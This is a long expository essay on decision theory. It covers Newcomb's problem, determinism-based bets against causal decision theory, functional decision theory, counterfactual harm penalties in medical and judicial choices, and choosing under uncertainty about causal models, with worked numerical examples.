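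A two-boxer could say that she does have an ordinary aim, which is to have the $1,000 she can see. The argument rules this out by assuming that she cares only about her total. She could still reject the principle, because comparing what we will get with what we would otherwise have got is a normal way to decide whether an act is worth doing. It is how Cheryl decides to eat the banana.

Two-boxers also disagree about why taking both boxes is right. The standard argument relies on a principle that favours any option that is better in every state the agent can't influence. Spencer and Wells give counterexamples to this principle in *Why Take Both Boxes?*. They still recommend taking both boxes, but their argument links rational choice to maximising actual value.

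### When the past and the laws allow only one act

A causal theorist can say that the player should hold fixed everything her act doesn't affect. This advice leads to a contradiction if the laws of nature are deterministic. The player affects neither the laws nor the complete state of the world long ago, but together they imply whatever she actually does. If she holds both fixed, she can't consistently suppose that she does anything else. *Decision-making under determinism* raises this problem for a person deciding whether to raise an arm.

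Arif Ahmed uses the problem to construct bets that appear to favour evidential decision theory. The following versions use simple stakes. Suppose an agent is certain that determinism is true, and let R be the claim that the distant past and the laws determined that she would raise her hand now. She wins or loses these amounts:

| | R is true | R is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the hand | +$1 | −$10 |
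| Keep it down | +$10 | −$1 |

The agent can't affect R, and keeping her hand down is better by $9 in either column. But R must be true if she raises her hand and false if she keeps it down, so she is certain to win $1 by raising it and to lose $1 by keeping it down. The other two outcomes are impossible, whereas the $1,001,000 prize in Newcomb's problem is only unlikely. The causal rule recommends keeping the hand down only because it counts these impossible outcomes.

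The second bet is on the laws. The agent is certain that L is true. She can accept a bet that pays $1 if L is true and costs her $10 if it is false, or she can decline. She should obviously accept. Lewis, however, held that if she had acted differently, the past would have been almost the same and a small miracle would have broken the laws. Suppose her probability of accepting is q. If she is in fact going to accept, L holds and she wins. If she is in fact going to decline, then on Lewis's account L would have been false if she had accepted, and she would have lost. The value of accepting is therefore

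q × 1 + (1 − q) × (−10) = 11q − 10

This is negative unless q is above 10/11. So an agent who thinks she will probably decline should decline, even though she is certain she would be betting on a truth.

If we hold the laws fixed and let the distant past vary with the act, we get the right answer for both bets. Accepting the bet on the laws wins $1, and so does raising the hand. But the prediction in Newcomb's problem is also in the past, so a causal theorist who lets the past vary has to explain why the prediction shouldn't vary too. The philosopher Adam Elga argues that no single way of supposing an act can give the intuitive answer about the laws and also recommend taking both boxes in a Newcomb problem whose prizes depend on the same laws.

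A structural causal model doesn't remove the difficulty. When we replace the equation for an act, we hold the act's causes fixed and suppose that they didn't have their usual effect. This is harmless if the model leaves out some influences on the act, because one of them could have changed the act. It becomes a problem when the agent is betting on the complete causes of her act, or on whether the equation for her act held.

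The published version of Gallow's paper (2022) describes the conflict as one between two conditionals that both seem true: if you had chosen differently, nobody would have broken the laws of nature, and if you had chosen differently, the initial conditions of the universe would have been the same. If determinism is true, standard theories have to reject at least one of them. McNamara (2024), in *Causal decision theory, context, and determinism*, attributes the problem to versions of causal decision theory that use counterfactuals.

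Hedden (2023) responds in *Counterfactual Decision Theory* by separating counterfactuals from causation. On this view, an agent should consider what would happen if she acted, whether or not her act would cause it. Under determinism, the laws or the past would be different if she acted differently, even though she can't cause that difference. Counterfactuals and causation also differ in the firing squad case. When both riflemen shoot, A's bullet may cause the death, but the prisoner would have died without it. Hedden thinks an agent in such cases should care about what would have happened.

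Gallow objects that this is not a rival to causal decision theory, because nearly all of causal decision theory's founders stated their theories in terms of counterfactuals. Lewis's dependency hypotheses, for instance, specify what the chances would be under each option. Even Brian Skyrms, who preferred to avoid counterfactuals, accepted a version that used them. If Gallow is right about the history, the disagreement is mostly about a name. The agent still has to decide which counterfactuals to use, and she can't tell from Hedden's distinction alone whether to hold fixed the past or the laws.

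Sandgren and Williamson (2020), in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, keep the counterfactual approach but distinguish counterfactuals that are relevant to a decision from those that aren't. *Decision, causality, and predetermination* proposes that an agent hold fixed the facts her choice doesn't affect, but evaluate each option assuming it is compatible with those facts. This gives the right answer to the bet on the past. When the agent evaluates raising her hand, she assumes that the past and the laws allow it, so R is true and she wins $1.

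This proposal may give up too much. If the unaffected facts include the whole past and all the laws, they are compatible only with the act the agent will perform. Assuming that an option is compatible with them is then the same as assuming that she takes it, which is what evidential decision theory recommends. To keep the case for taking both boxes, a defender would need a reason to exclude part of the past from those facts.

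### Knowing the outcome in advance

An agent could also have reliable evidence about something her act would normally affect. The householder whose crystal ball showed the front door on the ground had such evidence.

The unreliable firing squad shows how strange the resulting advice can be. Suppose the prisoner's sister can jam A's rifle, though doing so would leave her somewhat worse off, and an infallible seer tells her that her brother will die.

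If she treats the death as a fact that holds whichever option she takes, jamming the rifle is pointless. The counterfactual procedure treats the news as evidence about hidden causes, including what she herself will do. If she isn't going to jam the rifle, the probability that jamming it would have saved him is 0.12, since a dead prisoner would still have died without A's shot with probability 0.88. If she is going to jam it, the news implies that B will shoot, so jamming it makes no difference. Let q be her probability, given the news, that she will jam the rifle. The probability that jamming it would save him is then

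0.12 × (1 − q)

Her reason to jam the rifle weakens as she becomes more confident that she will do it. If a 6 per cent chance of saving him would just make up for what she would lose by jamming it, she should jam it when q is below one half and not when q is above it. If she does jam it, she knows in advance that she will fail.

In *Decision and foreknowledge*, Gallow argues that foreknowledge creates no new problems for causal decision theory, though this case looks like a serious one. Some of the supposed problems aren't problems, some belong to our theories of supposition, and others are old problems in a new form. The sister's changing advice seems to be an old problem. Gibbard and Harper described a man who tries to escape Death by choosing between two cities, knowing that Death has predicted his choice. As soon as he settles on one city, he has reason to prefer the other. The certainty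 of failure is harder to dismiss, because it gives the sister a reason to ignore what would have happened and consider only what will happen.

### Intervening on a decision procedure

In *Causal decision theories*, Yudkowsky describes the causal rule as imagining the world as it will be at the moment of action, changing only the physical act, and working out the consequences. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) say in *Functional Decision Theory* that an agent should instead treat its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and ask which output would have the best results.

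For Newcomb's problem, we can add a variable F for this output. A predictor that works by simulating the player computes the same function that she does, so F influences both the prediction and the act:

```
Prediction = F, with rare errors
Act        = F
```

Intervening on F affects the prediction. The expected payouts are $990,000 for do(F = one box) and $11,000 for do(F = both boxes), the same as under evidential decision theory.

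The two theories disagree about Cheryl, whose potassium deficiency doesn't depend on the output of her decision procedure. Intervening on that output leaves the probability of a deficiency at 0.2, so she should eat the banana. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore argue that their theory does better than causal decision theory in Newcomb's problem and better than evidential decision theory in the smoking lesion.

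Proponents of functional decision theory also say that it does better than causal and evidential decision theory in a problem from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A driver finds a stranded traveller in the desert and will take him to town only if she predicts that he will pay her once they arrive. When they reach the town, he has nothing more to gain by paying. Under causal and evidential decision theory, he should keep his money, so a good predictor would have left him in the desert. Under functional decision theory, he should pay, because his being in town depends on the output of his decision procedure.

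Under the usual rule, anything an agent has observed before it acts is an unaffected fact, so the agent can safely condition on it. But if the traveller intervenes on F, even his being in the town may be an affected fact, because the driver's prediction depended on F. He must therefore choose as though he did not yet know that she had rescued him. Critics can reasonably ask why he should pay to secure a rescue that has already happened.

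### Which variable to set

Pearl's method shows what follows when we set a variable, but we have to choose which variable to set. In *Decision theory*, an essay on an online forum, Anna Salamon identifies at least three that an agent could set. If it sets its physical act, it takes both boxes. If it sets its "innards", the physical machinery that produces the act, it takes one box, provided the predictor scans that machinery. If it sets the output of the abstract algorithm it runs, it also takes one box.

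The second and third options differ when there is no physical connection between the agents. Suppose two agents run the same algorithm in separate places, and each must choose whether to cooperate or exploit the other. Changing one agent's machinery doesn't affect the other agent, but changing their shared algorithm's output changes what both of them do. An agent that considers changes to that output will therefore cooperate.

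Intervening on the player's machinery is also less convincing once the variables have dates. The predictor scanned her machinery as it was yesterday. If she could rewire herself today, that would change her act but not the prediction. The argument for taking one box works only if a single variable represents her machinery on both days. Functional decision theory avoids this problem because a mathematical function has the same output on both days.

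But a mathematical function has only one output for each input. If the player's function in fact returns "both boxes", then supposing that it returns "one box" means supposing something mathematically impossible. Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, call such suppositions counterpossibles and try to formalise them, first with graphical models and then with a search for proofs. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) represents the theory as an intervention on a decision rule, and concludes that the theory needs something like a formal theory of logical causality.

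Without such a theory, nobody can say in general which arrows lead out of F. We can't find them by experiment, as we can with arrows between physical events, because no experiment can change what a function returns. One reader of Salamon's essay pointed out that we also can't always establish whether two programs give the same results for the same inputs. That reader preferred to compare the two physical processes directly rather than treat both as copies of one abstract object. We then have to judge how similar two processes must be to count as computing the same function, and the advice to cooperate depends on that judgement.

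Another reader described a predictor that looks at a dot on the player's forehead instead of simulating anyone. People with a red dot have always had a mental defect that makes them say "one box", and people with a blue dot have always had healthy brains. The dot doesn't depend on the output of the player's decision procedure, so functional decision theory recommends taking both boxes. The table compares this case with the earlier ones, assuming the player can't see her own dot.

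| | Predictor simulates the player | Predictor reads a dot | Cheryl's banana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition on the act | One box | One box | Don't eat |
| Intervene on the act | Both boxes | Both boxes | Eat |
| Intervene on the procedure's output | One box | Both boxes | Eat |

The middle column shows that, under functional decision theory, the player needs to know how the predictor works as well as how accurate it is. With these prizes, though, she doesn't need to know much. Let s be her probability that the predictor simulates her with 99 per cent accuracy, and suppose that otherwise it reads the dot. Setting the output to "one box" gains $980,000 × s on average and costs $1,000, so she should take one box if s is above about 0.1 per cent.

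A causal theorist will object that the player is no longer choosing between the acts in front of her. When she reaches the table, the opaque box is already full or empty, and in either case she leaves $1,000 behind if she takes only that box. Defenders of functional decision theory reply that players who follow their theory usually leave with a million dollars. Causal theorists can accept this, and can agree that it would have been worth paying before the prediction to become someone who takes one box, but they deny that this makes it rational to take one box afterwards.

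## Preferences that compare what happened with what would have happened

In Newcomb's problem, causal and evidential decision theorists disagree about which act to recommend, but they agree that the player cares only about how much money she gets. Some people also care about how things would otherwise have gone. A doctor may think it worse to kill a patient who would have recovered without treatment than to fail to save one whom treatment would have cured, although the patient dies in both cases. An agent with such preferences may need counterfactuals to choose, even if she can predict the results of her options without them.

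### The case for doing without counterfactuals

Suppose that an agent's utility depends only on its act a and the outcome y, and that z is everything it has observed so far. The expected utility of a is then

EU(a | z) = Σ_y P(y | do(a), z) × utility(a, y)

To use this formula, a doctor needs to know how likely recovery is with treatment and without it, but not how many patients would recover only with treatment. If two models give the same probabilities for the results of every act given z, they lead to the same choice, however much they differ on what would have happened to a particular patient.

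Dawid (2000), in *Causal Inference without Counterfactuals*, argues that counterfactuals are unnecessary, and can be misleading, for predicting the likely effects of an act. Dawid distinguishes asking whether aspirin will cure a headache from asking whether it did cure one, and only the second question requires a counterfactual.

Pearl, in *Comment*, a reply to Dawid's article, objects that the second question also matters for decisions. If aspirin cured this headache, it will probably help with the next one, so researchers can test the answer by following the same people through several headaches. For example, they could withhold aspirin from people whose last headache went away after taking it. If 70 per cent of them still had a headache half an hour later, and people's responses to aspirin don't change, then aspirin was the reason for 70 per cent of the earlier recoveries.

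This test relies on a persistence assumption. It directly measures how people fare without aspirin after they took it for an earlier headache and the headache went away. This is the effect of an act, given earlier evidence. Someone deciding whether to take aspirin for the next headache can use the result without interpreting it as a counterfactual.

Pearl also repeats the argument that people usually act on observations that the act could change, so most practical decisions resemble the second question. Hoyer (2006), in *The meaning of counterfactuals*, a letter published on Pearl's blog, answers by putting dates on the variables, as we did with the price of coffee. Pearl agreed that the problem disappears in a model with dates, but pointed out that the models in his book don't have them. He had also warned that Dawid's approach would require detailed dynamic models, or dated records for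 every set of observations someone might make.

That makes counterfactual notation convenient, but it doesn't show that an agent needs it. The rule for unaffected facts supports Dawid and Hoyer on this point, as long as utility depends only on the act and its outcome.

### One trial, two recommendations

Suppose a trial shows that 60 per cent of patients recover with a treatment and 50 per cent recover without it. We can't tell from these figures whether the treatment stops anyone from recovering. Call patients "helped" if they would recover only with the treatment and "harmed" if they would recover only without it. The helped must outnumber the harmed by 10 percentage points, but by the same reasoning about response types that we applied to Bob, the harmed could make up anywhere from 0 to 40 per cent of patients.

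Suppose a recovery is worth 1 and the doctor subtracts an extra penalty k for each person the treatment harms. The table shows three possibilities that fit the trial.

| | Nobody harmed | Some harmed | As many harmed as possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helped | 10% | 30% | 50% |
| Harmed | 0% | 20% | 40% |
| Recover either way | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Recover neither way | 40% | 20% | 0% |
| Value of treating, per patient | 0.1 | 0.1 − 0.2k | 0.1 − 0.4k |
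| Treatment is worthwhile if | always | k is below 0.5 | k is below 0.25 |

If k is 0, the doctor should treat in all three cases, as Dawid's argument implies. If k is 0.3, she should treat in the first two cases but not in the third. A larger trial would not help her, because it would only make the estimates of 60 and 50 per cent more precise.

If k is below 0.25, the trial is enough to show that she should treat, whatever share of people the treatment harms. If k is above 0.25, she can't decide from the trial alone. However large k is, it is always possible that nobody is harmed, so the trial can never show that she should withhold the treatment.

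If the doctor has to choose without knowing what share of patients would be harmed, she needs a rule for doing so. Ben-Michael, Imai and Jiang propose a penalty of this kind as a version of "do no harm". Their rule, as Sarvet and Stensrud (2023) describe it in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, is to find how far each option could fall short of the best one and take the option with the smaller worst case. In our example, withholding the treatment falls short by at most 0.1, which happens if nobody is harmed. Treating falls short by at most 0.4k − 0.1, which happens if 40 per cent are harmed. Under this rule, the doctor should treat if k is below 0.5.

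Sarvet and Stensrud note that this rule departs from classical decision theory. A doctor who maximised expected utility would use her own best estimate of the share harmed. If her estimate were 10 per cent, she would treat for any k below 1. But other doctors could make different estimates, and the trial couldn't show which was right.

### Selecting whom to treat

Ang Li and Judea Pearl had already studied a general version of this problem in 2019 under the name "unit selection", where the aim is to choose people according to how they would respond. We give each of the four types a gain, the value of treating someone of that type instead of leaving them untreated, and select groups with a high average gain.

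Usually the average gain depends on the unknown shares. Sarvet and Stensrud set out the exception, which Li and Pearl call gain equality:

gain(helped) + gain(harmed) = gain(recover either way) + gain(recover neither way)

The table shows why this works. Moving one column to the right adds 20 per cent of patients to each of the first two groups and takes the same number from each of the other two. If the gains balance, the average stays the same, so it doesn't matter which column is correct. With the doctor's penalty, the left side is 1 − (1 + k) = −k and the right side is 0, so the gains balance only if k is 0.

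Suppose a shop earns 10 from each sale and gives coupons worth 2. Sending a coupon gains the shop 8 if the customer buys only with a coupon, and loses it 10 if the coupon puts the customer off. It loses 2 if the customer would have bought anyway, and makes no difference if the customer never buys. The first two values add up to −2, as do the last two, so the equation holds and the shop can learn from an ordinary trial whether to send coupons to a group. The equation holds for any utility that depends only on the act and the outcome. The shop would need to know how many customers the coupon puts off only if it considered driving a customer away worse than losing the sale.

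Koch and Imai (2025), in *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss*, extend this to any number of options and outcomes. They consider losses, or negative utilities, that may depend on what would have happened under every option. They prove that trial data determine which policy has the lower average loss, whatever the population, if and only if the loss is additive. A loss is additive if it is a sum of parts that each depend on the outcome of only one option, plus a term that is the same whichever option is chosen. The doctor's penalty isn't additive, because a patient counts as harmed only if two outcomes differ in a particular way.

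With two options, every additive loss leads to the same choices as some ordinary loss that ignores counterfactuals, but with three or more it may not. Koch and Imai give the example of a judge who can release an arrestee, impose supervision or order detention, where detention prevents any new crime. The judge regrets being harsh when a milder option would also have prevented a crime.

To put numbers on this, suppose a new crime costs 100, supervision costs 20 and detention costs 26. The judge adds 10 for each milder option that would have worked. If released, 60 per cent of arrestees would commit no crime. The expected losses depend on how well supervision works:

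| | 70% commit no crime under supervision | 85% commit no crime under supervision |
|---|---|---|
| Release | 40 | 40 |
| Supervise | 30 + 20 + 6 = 56 | 15 + 20 + 6 = 41 |
| Detain | 26 + 6 + 7 = 39 | 26 + 6 + 8.5 = 40.5 |

The judge should detain in the first case and release in the second, although the results of release and detention are the same in both. An ordinary loss couldn't produce this reversal, because it compares release and detention only by their own results. A trial of the three options is enough to calculate all the figures, so preferences can depend on what would have happened without depending on anything untestable.

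### What records of people's own choices add

In *Personalized decision making*, Mueller and Pearl (2023) argue that we can learn more about who benefits from a treatment by combining a trial with records of what people chose for themselves. In one of their examples, a drug has the same average effect on men and women in a trial, yet the combined data show that it is safe for women and harms some men.

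These figures show how this can happen. The trial implies that 490 of 1,000 men would survive if they all took the drug and 210 if none did, and the numbers for 1,000 women are the same. The records show how many people survived among those who chose the drug and among those who declined it. Subtracting these survivors from the trial numbers gives how many people would have survived had they made the other choice.

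| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the drug and survived | 490 of 700 | 190 of 700 |
| Avoided the drug and survived | 210 of 300 | 210 of 300 |
| Choosers who would survive without it | 0 of 700 | 0 of 700 |
| Avoiders who would survive with it | 0 of 300 | 300 of 300 |
| Helped | 490 | 280 |
| Harmed | 210 | 0 |

For the men who avoided the drug, the calculation is 490 − 490 = 0. If every man had taken the drug, 490 would have survived, all of them men who wanted it. The drug would therefore have killed every man who avoided it, including the 210 who survived without it.

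Philip Dawid and Stephen Senn replied in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals* that the approach is "dangerously misguided" and that doctors should keep to ordinary decision theory. In an interview, *A Conversation with A. Philip Dawid* (2023), Dawid called Pearl's method of choosing whom to treat "utterly meaningless".

Sarvet and Stensrud object more specifically that an approach without counterfactuals can use the same records if it includes patients' intentions. A doctor who applies the intention-based criterion finds that the drug raises survival from 0 to 70 per cent among men who want it and lowers it from 70 per cent to 0 among men who don't. If she follows the men's wishes, 700 of them survive, compared with 490 if she treats them all. *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (2024) adds a general theorem that, under Mueller and Pearl's own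 minimal assumptions, the two approaches always agree about whether a treatment is harmful.

The reply works well for a doctor who can ask her patients what they want. If they arrive unconscious, she may have to treat all the men or none. Treating a man is then worth 0.28 − 0.21k on average, and treating a woman is worth 0.28. A doctor who cares only about survival should treat both sexes, but one whose k is above 4/3 should treat only the women. The number of men harmed still matters to the second doctor, and the two camps disagree about whether it should.

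### Is there anyone to harm?

Some critics think penalties for harm lead to absurd choices. In *Russian roulette*, Gelman and Mikhaeil (2024) imagine someone who has to play with one of two guns. The first gun, which is the status quo, kills with probability 1/6, and the second kills with probability 1/7. The player counts a death caused by switching as twice as bad as a life saved by switching is good.

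If the guns are independent, switching saves the player with probability 1/6 × 6/7 = 6/42 and kills the player with probability 5/6 × 1/7 = 5/42. Since 6/42 is less than twice 5/42, the player should keep the more dangerous gun.

Gelman and Mikhaeil contrast this with a snakebite for which there are two antidotes. The first fails for people with a genetic condition that affects a sixth of the population, and the second fails for people with another, independent condition that affects a seventh. The probabilities are the same as before, but here switching from the first antidote to the second would kill particular people whom the first would have saved. They think a preference for keeping the first makes more sense in this case, even if nobody knows who has which condition.

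The advice also depends on the assumption that the guns are independent. Suppose instead that a single random number decides both results, so that both guns kill if it is below 1/7 and only the first kills if it is between 1/7 and 1/6. Each gun is exactly as dangerous as before, but switching now never kills anyone who would otherwise have lived, so the advice changes. People's genes determine how the two antidotes' failures overlap, but it is hard to see what could determine the overlap for the guns, because nobody spins the cylinder of the gun that the player doesn't choose.

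Gelman and Mikhaeil's remedy is to calculate the chance of survival with each gun first, and apply the penalty only if switching lowers that chance. Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, object that this removes the asymmetry it was meant to preserve, since the player now picks the safer gun. They also show that the remedy is ambiguous, because a rule about individual lives and deaths can be written as several formulas that agree when outcomes are certain but disagree when we put in probabilities. One of these formulas again favours the more dangerous gun.

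They defend the original calculation by applying it to a bail hearing. Suppose 5/6 of arrestees would avoid rearrest if released and 6/7 would if the judge imposed cash bail. If the two outcomes are independent, bail prevents rearrest for about 14 per cent of arrestees and causes it for about 12 per cent. A judge might reasonably release them all, because it is worse for the state to push someone into crime than to fail to prevent a crime. The arithmetic is the same as for the guns, but arrestees plausibly differ in how they respond to bail, as patients differ in their genes.

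### Preferences that go in a circle

Concern with harm can also make preferences circular. *Counterfactual Harm* (Sawant and Stensrud, 2025) describes three options for a patient with latent tuberculosis and ranks the possible results from 1 (death) to 6 (a cure without side effects). With no treatment, the result is 1 with probability 1/6 and 4 otherwise. Strong antibiotics give 2 or 5, each with probability 1/2. Weak antibiotics give 6 with probability 1/6 and 3 otherwise.

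If the results are independent, strong antibiotics do better than no treatment with probability 7/12, and weak antibiotics do better than strong ones with the same probability. But giving no treatment does better than giving weak antibiotics with probability 25/36. A doctor who always prefers the option less likely to leave the patient worse off would switch from no treatment to strong antibiotics, from strong to weak, and from weak back to no treatment. All three options have an average rank of 3.5, so a doctor who used the ranks as utilities would be indifferent between them.

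Koch and colleagues reply that the doctor's preferences don't form a circle, because each option is defined partly by the alternative it is compared with. Taking strong antibiotics instead of nothing is a different prospect from taking them instead of weak ones. They prove that if we describe prospects this fully, a preference for minimising harm can satisfy all the standard axioms of expected utility theory, including the one that forbids circles.

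This answers the charge of inconsistency, but only by allowing a treatment's value to change with the alternatives. A patient who had to pay for each switch could still switch through all three treatments and end up back on the first with less money. To prevent this, the doctor could compare all three options at once using a single utility. Her choices would then form a consistent ranking, but her preference between two treatments might depend on a third she won't use, as the judge's did.

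### Reasons for choosing or for judging afterwards

Hoyer's letter gives an example in which counterfactuals seem to matter only after the event, if at all. Someone bets a dollar for their team on a roll of two dice, and can bet for or against a double six. They sensibly bet against it, and it comes up. The team would have won if they had bet the other way, but a reasonable team would still thank them for the bet. Hoyer concludes that we should judge people by the predicted results of their acts. In reply, Pearl describes a patient who dies of a rare allergy to a drug. The doctor followed accepted practice and isn't to blame, but the patient's family may deserve compensation if the patient would have lived without the drug.

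A manufacturer that expects to pay such compensation should consider it when deciding whether to sell the drug. But the payment is an ordinary outcome, so the manufacturer only has to predict what a court will award.

The same is true of regret, if it means an unpleasant feeling. Koch and colleagues use regret to explain two well-known experiments by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Most people preferred a sure $3,000 to an 80 per cent chance of $4,000, yet most preferred a 20 per cent chance of $4,000 to a 25 per cent chance of $3,000. No utility that depends only on the money can explain both choices, because the first requires $3,000 to be worth more than 0.8 times as much as $4,000, and the second requires it to be worth less. But someone who gambles in the first experiment and gets nothing knows they gave up a sure $3,000, whereas in the second they would probably have got nothing with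 the other option too.

People who expect to feel regret have a reason to avoid it, just as they would a headache. The feeling depends on what they will later learn or believe, and a standard utility can include it as part of the outcome. The doctor's penalty is different. She usually won't find out which of her patients she harmed, so if harm matters to her choice, it has to matter apart from any feeling it causes.

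The best argument against counting it is based on what the patients themselves want. Suppose that the treatment would help 50 per cent of patients and harm 40 per cent, and that nobody can tell them apart. A patient who only wants to recover will choose the treatment, because it raises the chance of recovery from 50 per cent to 60. A doctor who refuses because her k is 1 would override every patient's wishes to protect those the treatment would harm, and ten fewer patients in every hundred would recover.

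The penalty also depends on which option counts as doing something. If the treatment were already standard, withdrawing it would harm the 50 per cent whom it helps, and the same doctor would insist on keeping it. Sarvet and Stensrud add that medical ethics doesn't clearly support the penalty. They suggest that when results are uncertain, a doctor who meets the due standard of care does no harm, even if her treatment leaves some people worse off than they would have been otherwise.

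The best argument on the other side is that patients are different people. Helping the 50 who recover because of the treatment doesn't make up for what happens to the 40 who would have been well without it and are still ill because of what the doctor did. Most people think it wrong to kill one person to save another, even though the number of deaths is the same. If the difference between harming someone and failing to help can guide a choice when the doctor knows who will be harmed, it seems odd for it to stop mattering entirely when she knows only that 40 in every hundred will be. The argument is weaker if the patients have agreed to the risk, and stronger if somebody else imposes it on them, as a judge does with bail.

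Gelman and Mikhaeil suggest as a compromise that a general rule of doing no harm might be valuable enough to justify some objectively bad decisions. For instance, patients might be more willing to see doctors who follow it. This reason for following the rule would depend on the rule's ordinary consequences, which researchers could study without knowing how many people any treatment harms.

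## Choosing and learning when the causal structure is uncertain

In most of the examples so far, the agent knew the correct causal model and was unsure only about the background variables. People are often unsure about the model too. Records may show that smokers get cancer more often than nonsmokers without showing whether smoking causes cancer or a gene causes both smoking and cancer. An agent can then treat the causal structure as another unknown, alongside the background variables.

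David Lewis gave a rule for this in *Causal Decision Theory* (1981). A dependency hypothesis, K, is a full specification of how the things the agent cares about depend causally on its options. The agent doesn't know which hypothesis is true, so it averages over them:

U(a) = Σ_K P(K) × u(a, K)

P(K) is the agent's probability for K before it acts, and u(a, K) is how good option a would be if K were true.

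Structural causal models supply these hypotheses. A model, together with a setting of its background variables, determines the outcome of every option, so each such pair is a dependency hypothesis. An agent who is sure of the model averages only over the background, which gives the usual expected utility with do(a). An agent who is unsure of the model averages over models as well:

U(a) = Σ_M P(M) × Σ_y P(y | do(a), M) × utility(a, y)

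### Smoking under two causal models

Suppose 40 per cent of people smoke, and 20 per cent of smokers and 5 per cent of other people get cancer. A woman deciding whether to smoke knows these figures but not the reason for them. (In reality smoking does cause cancer, but she has no evidence beyond these figures.) She gives probability 0.3 to a model in which smoking causes the whole difference, and 0.7 to a model in which a gene causes both the smoking and the extra cancer. In the simplest version of the gene model, 40 per cent of people have the gene, and they are the ones who smoke.

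| Hypothesis | Probability | Risk if she smokes | Risk if she doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking causes the difference | 0.30 | 20% | 5% |
| A gene does, and she has it | 0.28 | 20% | 20% |
| A gene does, and she doesn't have it | 0.42 | 5% | 5% |
| Average | | 13.7% | 9.2% |

By this calculation, smoking adds 4.5 percentage points to her risk. If she conditioned on her act instead, she would compare a risk of 20 per cent with one of 5 per cent and find a 15-point gap under either model. If she adopted the likelier model, she would find no gap. Someone in her position should smoke if she enjoys it enough to accept 10 extra points of risk, but not if she would accept only 2.

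Suppose she notices that she is inclined to smoke, and that this inclination carries all the evidence her choice could give about the gene. If the gene model is true, she has the gene, and her risk is 20 per cent whatever she does. Her overall risk is then 20 per cent if she smokes and 0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 20 = 15.5 per cent if she doesn't. Both figures have gone up, but the gap is still 4.5 points.

The gap stays the same because it depends only on the probability that smoking is harmful and the size of the harm if it is, and her inclination to smoke affects neither. In both models, 40 per cent of people want to smoke, so wanting to smoke doesn't favour one model over the other. In the gene model, the bad news about her genes raises her risk by the same amount whether or not she smokes.

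Other feelings could change the gap. Suppose that very strong cravings affect 20 per cent of people if the gene model is true and 10 per cent if it isn't. If a woman has such a craving, it is evidence about the causal structure as well as about her genes. She should lower her probability that smoking is harmful from 0.30 to 0.03 / 0.17 = 0.18, and the gap shrinks to 2.6 points.

### What the agent may be unsure about

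An agent may be unsure which graph is correct, or may know the graph but not how strong the effects are. For a single choice, these two kinds of uncertainty can have the same result. Suppose the woman is certain that smoking causes 30 per cent of the difference between smokers and others, and that a gene causes the rest. Smoking then adds 0.3 × 15 = 4.5 points to her risk, and the averages are again 13.7 and 9.2 per cent. She needs to separate the two kinds of uncertainty only if she can learn more before a later choice, because different evidence would resolve each one.

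An agent may also be unsure how the outcomes of different options are related in a single case. If smoking causes the whole difference in risk, the woman's risk of cancer is 20 per cent if she smokes and 5 per cent if she doesn't. But the share of people who would get cancer only if they smoked could still be 15 per cent, if smoking protects nobody, or 19 per cent, if the two outcomes are independent. Her risk under each option is the same either way, so she doesn't need to know which is right unless, like the doctor who counts harm separately, she cares about what would otherwise have happened.

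The same distinction limits what we can infer from an agent's success. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) studies agents that perform well on a large set of test goals. We can infer the approximate probability of each result of each act from their behaviour, but even perfect performance doesn't generally let us infer how the results of two alternative acts at the same moment are related. The exception is an environment without chance, where each act has only one possible result.

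### Whether the act is evidence about the model

Lewis's rule uses the probabilities the agent assigns to the hypotheses before acting. Some agents' choices may be evidence about which hypothesis is true. Suppose that people who have thought hard about smoking tend to sense whether it is harmful. Of these people, 20 per cent smoke if it is harmful, and 60 per cent smoke if it is harmless. The gene does not influence their choices. The woman is one of them, and her probability that smoking is harmful is still 0.3.

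If she treats her choice as evidence, smoking lowers this probability to 0.06 / 0.48 = 0.125 and abstaining raises it to 0.24 / 0.52 = 0.46. Her risk is then 12.1 per cent if she smokes and 8.2 per cent if she doesn't, a gap of 3.9 points. Lewis's rule still gives a gap of 4.5 points. If she enjoys smoking enough to accept at most 4 extra points of risk, she should smoke according to the first method and abstain according to Lewis's rule.

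A causal decision theorist will say that she should ignore this evidence. Whether smoking causes cancer was settled long before she chose, and smoking a cigarette doesn't make cigarettes safer. We can represent the true structure as a variable that influences both her choice and her health. Her choice doesn't affect this variable, and do(smoke) removes the variable's influence on her choice, just as it would remove a gene's influence.

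An evidential decision theorist will reply that the agent is throwing away information. A bystander who saw her smoke would be right to think it a little more likely that smoking is harmless. She knows this, and knows that the bystander's reasoning applies to her own risk, so it seems odd that she can't use it.

The causal theorist's answer seems to me the better rule for choosing, because learning that smoking is safe is not a benefit that smoking brings about. But the evidential theorist is right that the information is useful, and the woman can use much of it without treating her act as evidence. If she notices which way she is leaning before she acts, her leaning is a fact that her act does not affect, and both theories allow her to condition on it. If people in her position do what they lean towards, a leaning towards smoking reduces the gap to 0.125 × 15 = 1.9 points and a leaning against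 it increases the gap to 6.9 points, so in either case she should do what she is leaning towards. The two theories still disagree about evidence she gets only by acting.

### Learning which model is true

An experiment would help the woman decide between her two original models, but more records of the same kind would not, because both models predict exactly the same records. If researchers assigned people to smoke or not to smoke, the causal model would predict cancer rates of 20 per cent among the smokers and 5 per cent among the non-smokers, while the gene model would predict 11 per cent in both groups. Seeing one person assigned to smoke get cancer would multiply the odds in favour of the causal model by 20/11, raising its probability from 0.30 to 0.44.

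We can also calculate what such knowledge is worth. Suppose she values smoking as much as avoiding 6 points of risk, and let c be her probability that smoking is harmful. Smoking is worth 6 − 15c and abstaining is worth 0, so the value of her best option is

max(6 − 15c, 0)

At c = 0.3 this is 1.5. If she could learn the truth first, she would smoke only if it were harmless, for an average value of 0.7 × 6 = 4.2. Knowing the truth is therefore worth 2.7 points of risk to her.

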